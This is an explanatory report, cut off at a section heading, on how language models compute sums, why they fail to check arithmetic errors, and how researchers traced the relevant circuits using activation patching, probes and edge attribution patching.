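# How Language Models Compute Arithmetic and Why They Fail to Check It

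## What it takes for a language model to check a sum

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given "5 + 8 =", even a small model puts nearly all its probability on 13. In this report, computation means producing the result of an arithmetic expression, and validation, or checking, means judging whether an arithmetic statement already in the text is correct. Some models that can compute a sum do badly at checking one. This gap has become a small research topic in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts.

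*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) uses thousands of prompts that ask a language model to judge a worked solution to a word problem. The prompts come from eight templates, with varied names, objects and numbers. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the worked solution is "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word is its verdict, "valid" or "invalid".

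A real check of Jane's solution has four steps:

1. Find the operands, 5 and 8, in the text.
2. Add them to get 13.
3. Compare 13 with the number in the text, 16.
4. Turn the mismatch into the word "invalid".

Step 2 is the only step that produces a number not in the text. A model can skip it by comparing the number after the equals sign with the number of apples in the last sentence and outputting "valid" if they match. This shortcut works more often than one might expect.

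| Written solution | Real check | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, Jane has 13 apples | valid | valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, Jane has 13 apples | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13, Jane has 16 apples | invalid | invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, Jane has 16 apples | invalid | valid |

Only the last row, a consistent error (the same wrong number in both places), distinguishes the two procedures. A model that never adds could get a perfect score on a test set without such rows. Bertolazzi and colleagues trace much of their models' behaviour to components that compare the written numbers in roughly this way.

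In the real check, step 2 must also come before step 3, because step 3 needs the output of step 2. Whether a network can run the steps in that order depends on where in the network each one happens.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or pieces of numbers. Models split numbers differently. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the number 10 as one token in Llama-3, two in Qwen and three in Phi, which uses a separate token for the space before the digits. A Qwen model therefore splits "16" into "1" and "6", while a Llama model keeps it as one token. In the Jane prompts, every sum and every wrong result lies between 10 and 19, so for a Qwen model the first token of the number is always "1" and only the second token distinguishes 13 from 16.

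Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the two smallest models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, this vector has 1,536 entries and there are 28 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a plain sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. After $L$ layers:

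$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is what the attention heads of layer $l$ add, and $m^{(l)}$ is what its MLP adds. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 12 heads in each layer, 336 in all. For position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $A_{ij}$, the attention score, and these weights sum to one. It then reads a mixture of the vectors at those positions and writes the result into the stream at $i$:

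$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies, while the scores $A_{ij}$ determine where it copies from. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. A high score between the "6" of "Jane has 16 apples" and the "6" of "5 + 8 = 16" therefore shows which position the head reads, but we need a separate experiment to learn what the rest of the network does with the copied information.

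The MLP is the feed-forward part of a layer, and it transforms the vector at one token position at a time. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) points out that information moves between tokens only in the attention layers. Attention heads therefore have to bring information about the 5 and the 8 to the same position before an MLP there can combine them.

An attention head in layer 12 reads the vectors of earlier tokens as they are when they enter layer 12. If the number 13 first appears in the residual stream at the equals sign in layer 20, no head in layer 12 can read it, at that position or any later one. Early layers can use a result computed in a later layer only if the model writes it out, because the result then enters the first layer as a token.

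After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The last position matters most here because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, it is the only one with access to the entire prompt. For Jane's problem, the relevant quantity is the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid". A difference of $d$ means that "invalid" is $e^d$ times as probable as "valid", so a difference of 2 gives odds of about 7 to 1.

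A circuit is a small set of these components, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers hope to find that a few heads and MLPs account for the verdict on Jane's apples, and then to work out what each one does.

### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers interfere with them. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, and the change in the output shows what that activation causes. It takes two prompts that differ as little as possible:

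- an error prompt, "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", for which the model outputs "invalid";
- an error-free prompt, "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", for which it outputs "valid".

The error prompt has the wrong number in one place only, because the method needs a pair on which the model gets both verdicts right. With 16 in both places the models mostly output "valid" for both prompts, and then there is no difference to trace. (Anyone who goes to the original paper should know that Bertolazzi and colleagues call the error prompt "clean" and the error-free prompt "corrupt". The error prompt is the one that brings out the behaviour they study.)

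The procedure then runs like this:

1. Run the model on the error prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the error-free prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the error-free prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say one attention head in layer 12, with the output saved in step 1. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2.
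5. Repeat for the other components.

Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is +3 on the error prompt and −3 on the error-free one. If patching a single head raises the error-free difference from −3 to 0, that head's output is enough to close half the gap. If the difference stays at −3, the head's output cannot change it by itself.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference over other measures. It is roughly linear in what a component adds to the residual stream, and it is unaffected by components that raise both words' logits equally. But the model strongly favours "valid" on the error-free run, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower the "valid" logit and look like error detection. Inspecting the two logits separately guards against this.

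The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the error run into the error-free run tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce "invalid", while copying the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different results. If the verdict requires two components together, copying only one has no effect, so the sufficiency test misses both, but the necessity test finds each. If either component is enough, the necessity test misses both. Such redundancy occurs in real models, where backup heads take over when an experimenter disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

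Patching can only find components that treat the two prompts differently. It misses any component that recognises the text as English, or as a question about apples, because that component behaves the same in both runs. The pair of prompts above for Jane's problem also differs in two respects, since in the error prompt the sum is false and the two written numbers disagree. A head with a large patching effect might be responding to either difference. Patching on this pair can show where the information behind the verdict comes from, but distinguishing the real check from the shortcut requires going back to the consistent error.

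Testing components one at a time also has a limit. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, that result generally cannot show whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. They compared patching two sites separately with patching both at once, in 185 runs across three models. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) under joint patching. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In the one published circuit they tested directly, a well-known one in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

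### Probes

Patching requires some idea of which behaviour to look for in the output. A probe answers a different kind of question, namely what information a vector contains. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a prediction.

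For Jane's problem, the quantity is the correct sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer at several token positions, each on 4,000 vectors, and tested it on 800 others. They took the vectors from prompts with consistent errors. This is a sensible choice because Jane's prompt then contains 16 twice and never 13, so a probe cannot succeed by reading a copy of the written result. If it predicts 13, the information must come from the operands.

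The probe may still be doing the addition. The vectors may encode 5 and 8 in a form that lets a flexible enough classifier compute the sum, which is one reason to keep probes simple. But when a simple probe scores low, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

The more serious limit is that probing does not show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A vector can hold information that no later component uses. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method's shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*, and this central difficulty remains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information "left over" from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated the effect with synthetic data. Models encoded properties that were of no use for their task, and probes detected them well above chance.

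*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. A probe could read the count accurately from parts of the final layer, although patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. The result may not hold for sums in text, but it shows that probe accuracy is not a reliable measure of causal importance.

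For Jane's apples, a successful probe would show that 13 is present somewhere in the network while the model outputs "valid". Testing whether the verdict depends on that 13 requires an intervention, such as patching. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes another, called amnesic probing, which removes the information the probe has identified and measures whether the behaviour changes.

### The behaviour that prompted the circuit work

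Researchers noticed that language models are weak at checking sums well before anyone looked for a circuit that might explain it. This surprised some, because much early work on self-correction was based on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, according to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by having a model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again. On 200 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the true answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They attributed the drop to the models' inability to judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also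 suggested that a request for review is an extra prompt, which can steer the model away from a good first answer. The drop after two rounds amounts to 13 problems, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) split self-correction into finding a mistake and repairing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the model PaLM 2, marked the first wrong step in each, and asked five models to find it. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87% overall. On multistep arithmetic it never got above 44%, although human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly about where those mistakes were. When the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. The rate was lowest for arithmetic, at 18%, compared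 with 11% when the location was random, so the title's claim that models can correct errors fits arithmetic less well than the other tasks.

These results are for models from 2023, and reasoning models have since done far better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that o3 locates 91.0% of the errors on the same arithmetic task. The 2023 results left open whether the model lacked the right number or had it and failed to use it, and measuring outputs could not settle this.

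Single-digit addition is a good place to study checking because we can rule out an inability to add. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, that completed the sums in their prompts correctly every time. They then gave the models pairs of solutions, one free of errors and one with a consistent error like Jane's 16 apples, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both solutions correctly. Phi-3-Mini did best, with 41% of pairs correct, while the other three models each got fewer than one pair in eight.

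## How language models compute a sum

A model that can add 5 and 8 may or may not be able to use the sum to check Jane's solution, depending on where in the network the 13 appears. Several groups have traced sums through different models to find where the result appears. They largely agree that attention heads copy information about the operands to the position just before the answer, and that MLPs in later layers turn it into the result, but they disagree about how the MLPs do this.

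### Bringing the operands together

Much of the causal evidence goes back to *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, questions on all four basic operations, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They then replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer, at one token position at a time, with its output from a question with different operands. The effects were large in the first MLP at the operands' positions, and at the last position in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

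The effect of the late MLPs is ambiguous, because they might hold the result or just pass on the operands. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component between the two questions should still have an effect if it carries the operands, but not if it carries the result, because both results are 32. On these pairs, the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the attention layers showed no comparable change. The late MLPs of three other models showed the same drop, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-J.

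When a text says how many apples and pens Paul has, a model asked for the number of apples only needs to copy it. On such questions, the late MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect. Of the 400 most influential neurons in layer 19, only 22 to 23% were also among the most influential for arithmetic, compared with about 10% expected by chance. GPT-J therefore relies on its late MLPs much more when it has to calculate a number than when it can copy one from the text.

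Only a few attention heads copy the operands to the last position. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads reproduces 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. Eleven of the 20 do this copying, and nine of those eleven are in layers 9 to 14.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, seems to compute both the intermediate and final results of expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2) at the last position, rather than working out 6 − 2 when it reaches the closing bracket. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, found that the top 1% of connections between components recovered 85% of the model's performance on such expressions, on average. To see what a vector contained, they copied it into a run on an expression made of zeros and looked at which number came out. They could recover the operands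 from the operands' own positions, but the intermediate 4 and the final 7 only from the last position, starting at about layer 31. For some types of expression, the intermediate result faded in the later layers as the final one became clearer, which suggests that the MLPs there convert one into the other.

### Three accounts of what the MLPs do

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models add using a bag of heuristics rather than a single procedure. They studied Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The circuit they identified recovered 96% of the full model's performance on its own (a faithfulness of 0.96), measured by the logit of the correct answer. It needed about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of its later MLP layers.

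Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 by raising the logits of the numbers in that range. For 5 + 8, one neuron might raise the logits of all numbers from 10 to 20, another those of all odd numbers, and a third those of all numbers ending in 3. No single neuron computes 13, but 13 gets the highest logit because all three neurons raise it.

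Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. That figure depends on categories they chose themselves, as they acknowledge, so the knockout experiments are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and hurt other prompts less. The account also explains errors. Prompts that the model got wrong had enough matching neurons, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit than they did on prompts it got right.

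**Rotation on a helix.** Kantamneni and Tegmark see a more orderly method in much the same models. They looked at GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In their account, the vector for a number $a$ combines a straight line with four circles:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

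The brackets hold nine quantities: a linear term, plus one cosine and one sine for each of the four periods $T$. The matrix $C$ maps them into the residual stream. The linear term gives a line and each cosine-sine pair gives a circle, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle with period 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, on which 3, 13 and 23 share a position.

To add on this clock, the model has to add angles. The number 5 sits at 180° and 8 at 288°. Together they make 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3. On the circle with period 100 the angles are 18° and 28.8°, and their sum, 46.8°, is the position of 13. Adding the two vectors would not achieve this, because the cosine of a sum is not the sum of the cosines:

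$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

The model needs products of the two inputs or something equivalent, and only a nonlinear component such as an MLP can supply them.

The evidence for the helix is good. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced an operand's vector in GPT-J with its nine-number approximation, this raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector and 6.13 for a standard statistical compression of the same size. The evidence for the rotation is weaker. In GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 use the operands' helices to produce one for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert this into the answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two angles, and the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

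**Parallel paths.** In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They studied features, which are units extracted from the model's activations that are easier to interpret than neurons, and found two parallel paths. One combines rough values of the operands to estimate a sum of around 92. The other computes the last digit exactly. In this path, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

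The last-digit path discards the 1 of 6 + 9 = 15, and no step explicitly carries it. The rough path makes up for the missing 1 as long as its estimate is off by less than 5. This case study covers one model and one kind of prompt, so it shows that a model can add this way but doesn't establish how common the method is.

### Where the accounts fit together

These descriptions overlap. A neuron that promotes every answer ending in 3 repeats its response every ten numbers, so it has a period of 10, and a neuron that promotes odd answers has a period of 2. A neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180 tracks approximate size, like the rough path in Claude. The heuristics could therefore be the same mechanism as the circles, examined one neuron at a time.

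Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. In the layer 18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that contribute to addition. These neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum for its own circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 on the circle with period 2, and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. These remainders fit 14, but they also fit 24 and 34, so the model also needs some information about size. The circle with period 100 separates those three numbers, but 16, 17 and 18 lie almost on top of each other on it, and parity helps to tell them apart. This is close to the split between size and last digit in Claude.

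Llama also uses the same neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the residual stream from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the expected sum, or a number 100 too high, in over 60% of cases. They also patched from questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, and it output the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model often had the right sum but failed to convert it into the right month, which is similar to accepting "5 + 8 = 16" despite being able to add.

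Researchers still disagree about parts of this mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their natural size to change the model's answer by moving it around them, so the later layers probably use other information too. The role of each component may also vary between models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, report that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer while attention layers do most of the modular part. Their main model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. In GPT-J the MLPs seem to do both. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, since the model also has neurons for particular digit patterns and for identical operands. The models in the two studies largely overlap, so a difference between models cannot settle that question.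 At present, it seems most likely that models use a mixture of periodic and more irregular rules.

### Raw sums and carries in longer numbers

In the studies of two-number addition above, except the one of Claude, most answers were single tokens. A model that writes one digit at a time has a harder problem because it starts from the left and, at each digit, needs the carry from columns it has not yet written.

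Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The tens column has a raw sum of 2 + 9 + 3 = 14. The units add up to 11 and contribute a carry of 1, which makes 15 and so the digit 5. In general, with $r_p$ for the raw sum of column $p$, $c_p$ for the carry into it and $s_p$ for the correct digit:

$$s_p \equiv r_p + c_p \pmod{10}, \qquad c_p = \lfloor \Phi_p \rfloor, \qquad \Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \dots$$

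The quantity $\Phi_p$ is the carry before rounding down. For the hundreds column it is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. At the fifth digit of the answer, simple probes on the final layer could read the last digit of the raw sum with 98.60% accuracy and the carry with 96.84%. The researchers propose that the model holds a slightly noisy version of $\Phi_p$ and rounds it down. If so, a little noise could push a value of 1.98 past 2 and change the result, while 1.51 would be safe from noise of that size. The model's errors did peak near whole numbers and were rare halfway between them. About 93% of the wrong digits that the researchers classified were off by one. The estimated standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.25 for sums of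 five.

They then built a consistency check for each digit:

1. One probe reads the raw sum, and another estimates $\Phi_p$.
2. The check lists every digit that the raw sum allows, given any carry within 0.1 of the estimate.
3. If the model's digit is on the list, it stays. Otherwise the raw sum plus the rounded-down carry replaces it.

This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56% and whole-sum accuracy from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. In a stricter version without the tolerance, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true raw sum raised it only to 90.5%, so errors in the carry lower accuracy more than errors in the raw sum.

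Wen and colleagues take the repairs as evidence that the model keeps the correct components even when it outputs a wrong digit. That is plausible, but the probes in the check were small neural networks trained on correct values, and they may have done some of the arithmetic themselves. A cruder method, replacing each digit with the output of a probe for the correct one, reached 89.13%, so most of the gain does not depend on comparing raw sums with carries. In either case the checking happens outside the model. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Qwen makes such a comparison on its own. (Other probes try to predict directly whether an answer is wrong, which is a separate use of the same kind of information.)

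### Symbols, words and code

Jane's sum appears inside a word problem, while most of these experiments used bare expressions or short questions. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the format matters. They gave three Llama-3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons in the later MLPs separately for each format. The rankings overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less in longer lists. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

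Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that these failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from separate circuits.

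The first half of this conclusion needs some care because the neurons in question help to write the answer, so copying their activations from a run with the same operands largely transplants the answer. This shows that the late neurons work the same way in each format, but not what went wrong in the failed run. Attention may have delivered the wrong information in that run, and the study did not examine the attention heads. The neurons' roles were also similar but not identical across formats, as 53.9% of the shared addition neurons fell under exactly the same set of rules in all three. The useful finding for Jane's problem is that the model does not use a different set of late MLP neurons when a sum appears in a story.

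### When and where the result becomes available

The studies used different methods, but they place the result at similar depths.

| Model | Layers | Task | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | sums of numbers up to 99 | MLPs 14–18 build it, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | four operations | probes read it from layer 16 (Nikankin and colleagues) or 19 (Naganna and colleagues) |
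| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | sums, months, weekdays, hours | after the MLP of layer 18, according to Feucht and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | four operations, three formats | layer 18, according to Naganna and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | four operations, three formats | layer 14, according to Naganna and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | three ten-digit numbers | layer 24, according to Wen and colleagues |
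| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | mixed expressions | about layer 31, according to Li and colleagues |

In every model but the smallest, the result appears between half and two thirds of the way up the layers. The two figures for Llama-3-8B probably differ because the probes had different training data and the researchers set different thresholds. Naganna and colleagues count a result as available once a probe gets more than half of the answers right, and their probes had to distinguish up to 1,000 possible answers. A sum as easy as 5 + 8 may therefore be ready somewhat earlier. With their probes, Bertolazzi and colleagues also found the sum only in the upper layers of their models.

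The token position is just as consistent. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at every position, and only the one directly before the answer gave high accuracy. If a model stores 16 as one token, this position in "5 + 8 = 16" is the equals sign, or whatever token comes just before the number. A Qwen model stores each digit as a separate token, so the digit that distinguishes 13 from 16 doesn't have to be ready until one token later, at the "1".

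Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at these positions are the same whether the text continues with 13 or 16. A model that would have completed the sum correctly therefore computes the 13 even while it processes Jane's wrong solution. But the model produces its verdict at the end of the prompt, and only attention heads in layers after those that compute the 13 can bring it there. A 28-layer model that finishes the sum in layer 18, counting from 0, has layers 19 to 27 left to fetch the 13, compare it with 16 and produce "invalid". Judging by the probes, Llama-3.2-1B has only one layer left for these steps.

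## How the circuit that detects arithmetic errors was found

A 13 somewhere in the network helps to check Jane's solution only if the components that produce the verdict can use it. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for those components in four small models that differ in architecture, size and training: Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B. The two Qwen models have the same architecture, but the second specialises in mathematics. In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, the researchers used the results to explain why "current LLMs" miss simple arithmetic errors. In the abstract published that November, they limited the explanation to "smaller-sized LLMs".

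### The prompts and the pair rule

Each prompt starts with an instruction such as "Does the following reasoning chain contain any mistakes?" The instruction also names the two words to choose from, which are valid/invalid, correct/incorrect or right/wrong. The word problem and its worked solution follow. The eight templates word the problem and solution differently. One labels the numbers inside the equation, as in "5 (original) + 8 (added) = 13 (total)". The names, objects and verbs come from fixed lists, and the researchers kept only words that the models represent as single tokens. Within a template, every element is therefore at the same token position in every prompt, which lets the researchers compare activations from different prompts position by position.

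The operands are single digits with a two-digit sum, and the wrong number is another number from 10 to 19. There are two types of error:

- an error in the result, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples";
- an error in the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples".

For each template and error type, the researchers generated 6,000 pairs of an error prompt and its error-free counterpart, or 96,000 pairs in all. Only 45 ordered pairs of digits have a two-digit sum, and each sum has nine possible wrong values, so there are only 405 different arithmetic mistakes, and the rest of the variety is in the wording.

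As with the consistent errors, a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. This is stricter than accuracy on single prompts, because a model that always outputs "valid" scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The table gives the average and standard deviation across the eight templates.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Error in the result | Error in the final answer |
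|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 60.5% ± 10.9 | 59.0% ± 10.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 99.0% ± 2.2 | 98.5% ± 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 | 87.7% ± 12.5 | 86.4% ± 13.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 32 | 32 | 89.5% ± 26.8 | 89.4% ± 26.8 |

A shortcut, comparing the two written numbers, would get all of these pairs right, yet Qwen-2.5-1.5B fails on about 40% of them. The math version of the model fails on almost none. Phi-3-Mini averages 89.5%, but its performance is uneven. Its standard deviation of 27 points is about what one would see if the model were nearly perfect on seven templates and got only a quarter of the pairs right on the eighth.

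For each model, the researchers then discarded every pair it had judged wrongly, because patching needs two runs with different verdicts. The circuit for Qwen-2.5-1.5B therefore describes how the model behaves on the roughly 60% of pairs it gets right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that circuits often reproduce a model's correct predictions much better than its specific mistakes.

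### Scoring connections instead of components

The search was for edges, the connections through which the output of one component reaches the input of a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input of each component is the sum of everything that earlier components have written:

$$v_j = \sum_{i} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of component $i$ and $v_j$ is the input of component $j$. An experimenter can change one term of this sum for one receiving component without changing it for the others. Suppose the MLP in layer 13 and a head in layer 20 both take input from a head in layer 12. Patching the layer 12 head's output changes both inputs, while patching its edge to the MLP changes only the MLP's input.

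An attention head has three inputs. The query and the key together determine the attention scores, and the value determines what the head copies. An edge can end at any of the three, so a circuit made of edges also shows whether an earlier component affects which positions the head attends to or what it copies from them.

At this level of detail, Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position, so an 80-token prompt has almost 6.8 million. Testing them all by activation patching would take a separate run of the model for each edge and each pair of prompts.

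Bertolazzi and colleagues used an approximation called edge attribution patching, which needs only three passes per pair. Nanda introduced the idea for single activations in *Attribution Patching*. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

Let $P(z)$ be the logit difference, "invalid" minus "valid", on the error-free prompt when one edge carries the value $z$ and the experimenter changes nothing else. The edge normally carries $z_{\text{free}}$. Activation patching replaces this with $z_{\text{err}}$, the value from the error prompt, and measures

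$$P(z_{\text{err}}) - P(z_{\text{free}})$$

For a small enough change, a smooth function is close to a straight line. The first-order Taylor expansion of $P$ around $z_{\text{free}}$ is

$$P(z_{\text{err}}) \approx P(z_{\text{free}}) + (z_{\text{err}} - z_{\text{free}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\right|_{z = z_{\text{free}}}$$

Moving $P(z_{\text{free}})$ to the left-hand side gives an estimate of the patching effect. Its absolute value is the edge's attribution score:

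$$s = \left|\,(z_{\text{err}} - z_{\text{free}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\right|_{z = z_{\text{free}}}\right|$$

The first factor is how much the activation differs between the two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the verdict is to that activation.

To see how the two combine, suppose an edge carries only two numbers and the logit difference on the error-free prompt is −3.

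1. On the error-free prompt the edge carries (0.2, 1.0), and on the error prompt (1.2, 0.5). The difference is (1.0, −0.5).
2. The gradient on the error-free prompt is (2.0, −1.0), so raising the first number by a tiny amount raises the logit difference by twice that amount, and raising the second lowers it by the same amount.
3. The dot product is 1.0 × 2.0 + (−0.5) × (−1.0) = 2.5. The estimate is that patching this edge would move the logit difference from −3 to −0.5.

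A second edge runs from the same component to a different reader, where the gradient is (0.1, 0.2). The dot product is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so this edge scores zero even though it carries the same change as the first. If actually patching the first edge moved the logit difference only to −1.2, because a later component saturates, the estimate would be 0.7 too high.

This saves computation because $v_j$ is a plain sum. Adding a little to $z_i$ on its way into $v_j$ has the same effect as adding it to $v_j$ directly, so all the edges that end at one input have the same gradient. Syed and colleagues point out that one backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, therefore gives the gradients for every edge. The differences come from two forward passes, one per prompt. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 365 differences at each token position, one for each of the 336 heads and 28 MLPs and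 one for the token embedding. Each edge score is then the dot product of a difference and a gradient that have already been computed. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one by one. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran all their experiments in about 350 hours on one GPU.

Nanda found that the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for an entire residual stream. This supports using it on edges, but Syed and colleagues found that it only weakly matched true patching effects on one task ($R^2$ = 0.27).

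Because the ranking uses absolute values, an edge that pushes strongly towards "valid" on an error prompt ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards "invalid". Adding an edge to the circuit can therefore weaken its verdict as well as strengthen it.

### Faithfulness and the search for a circuit

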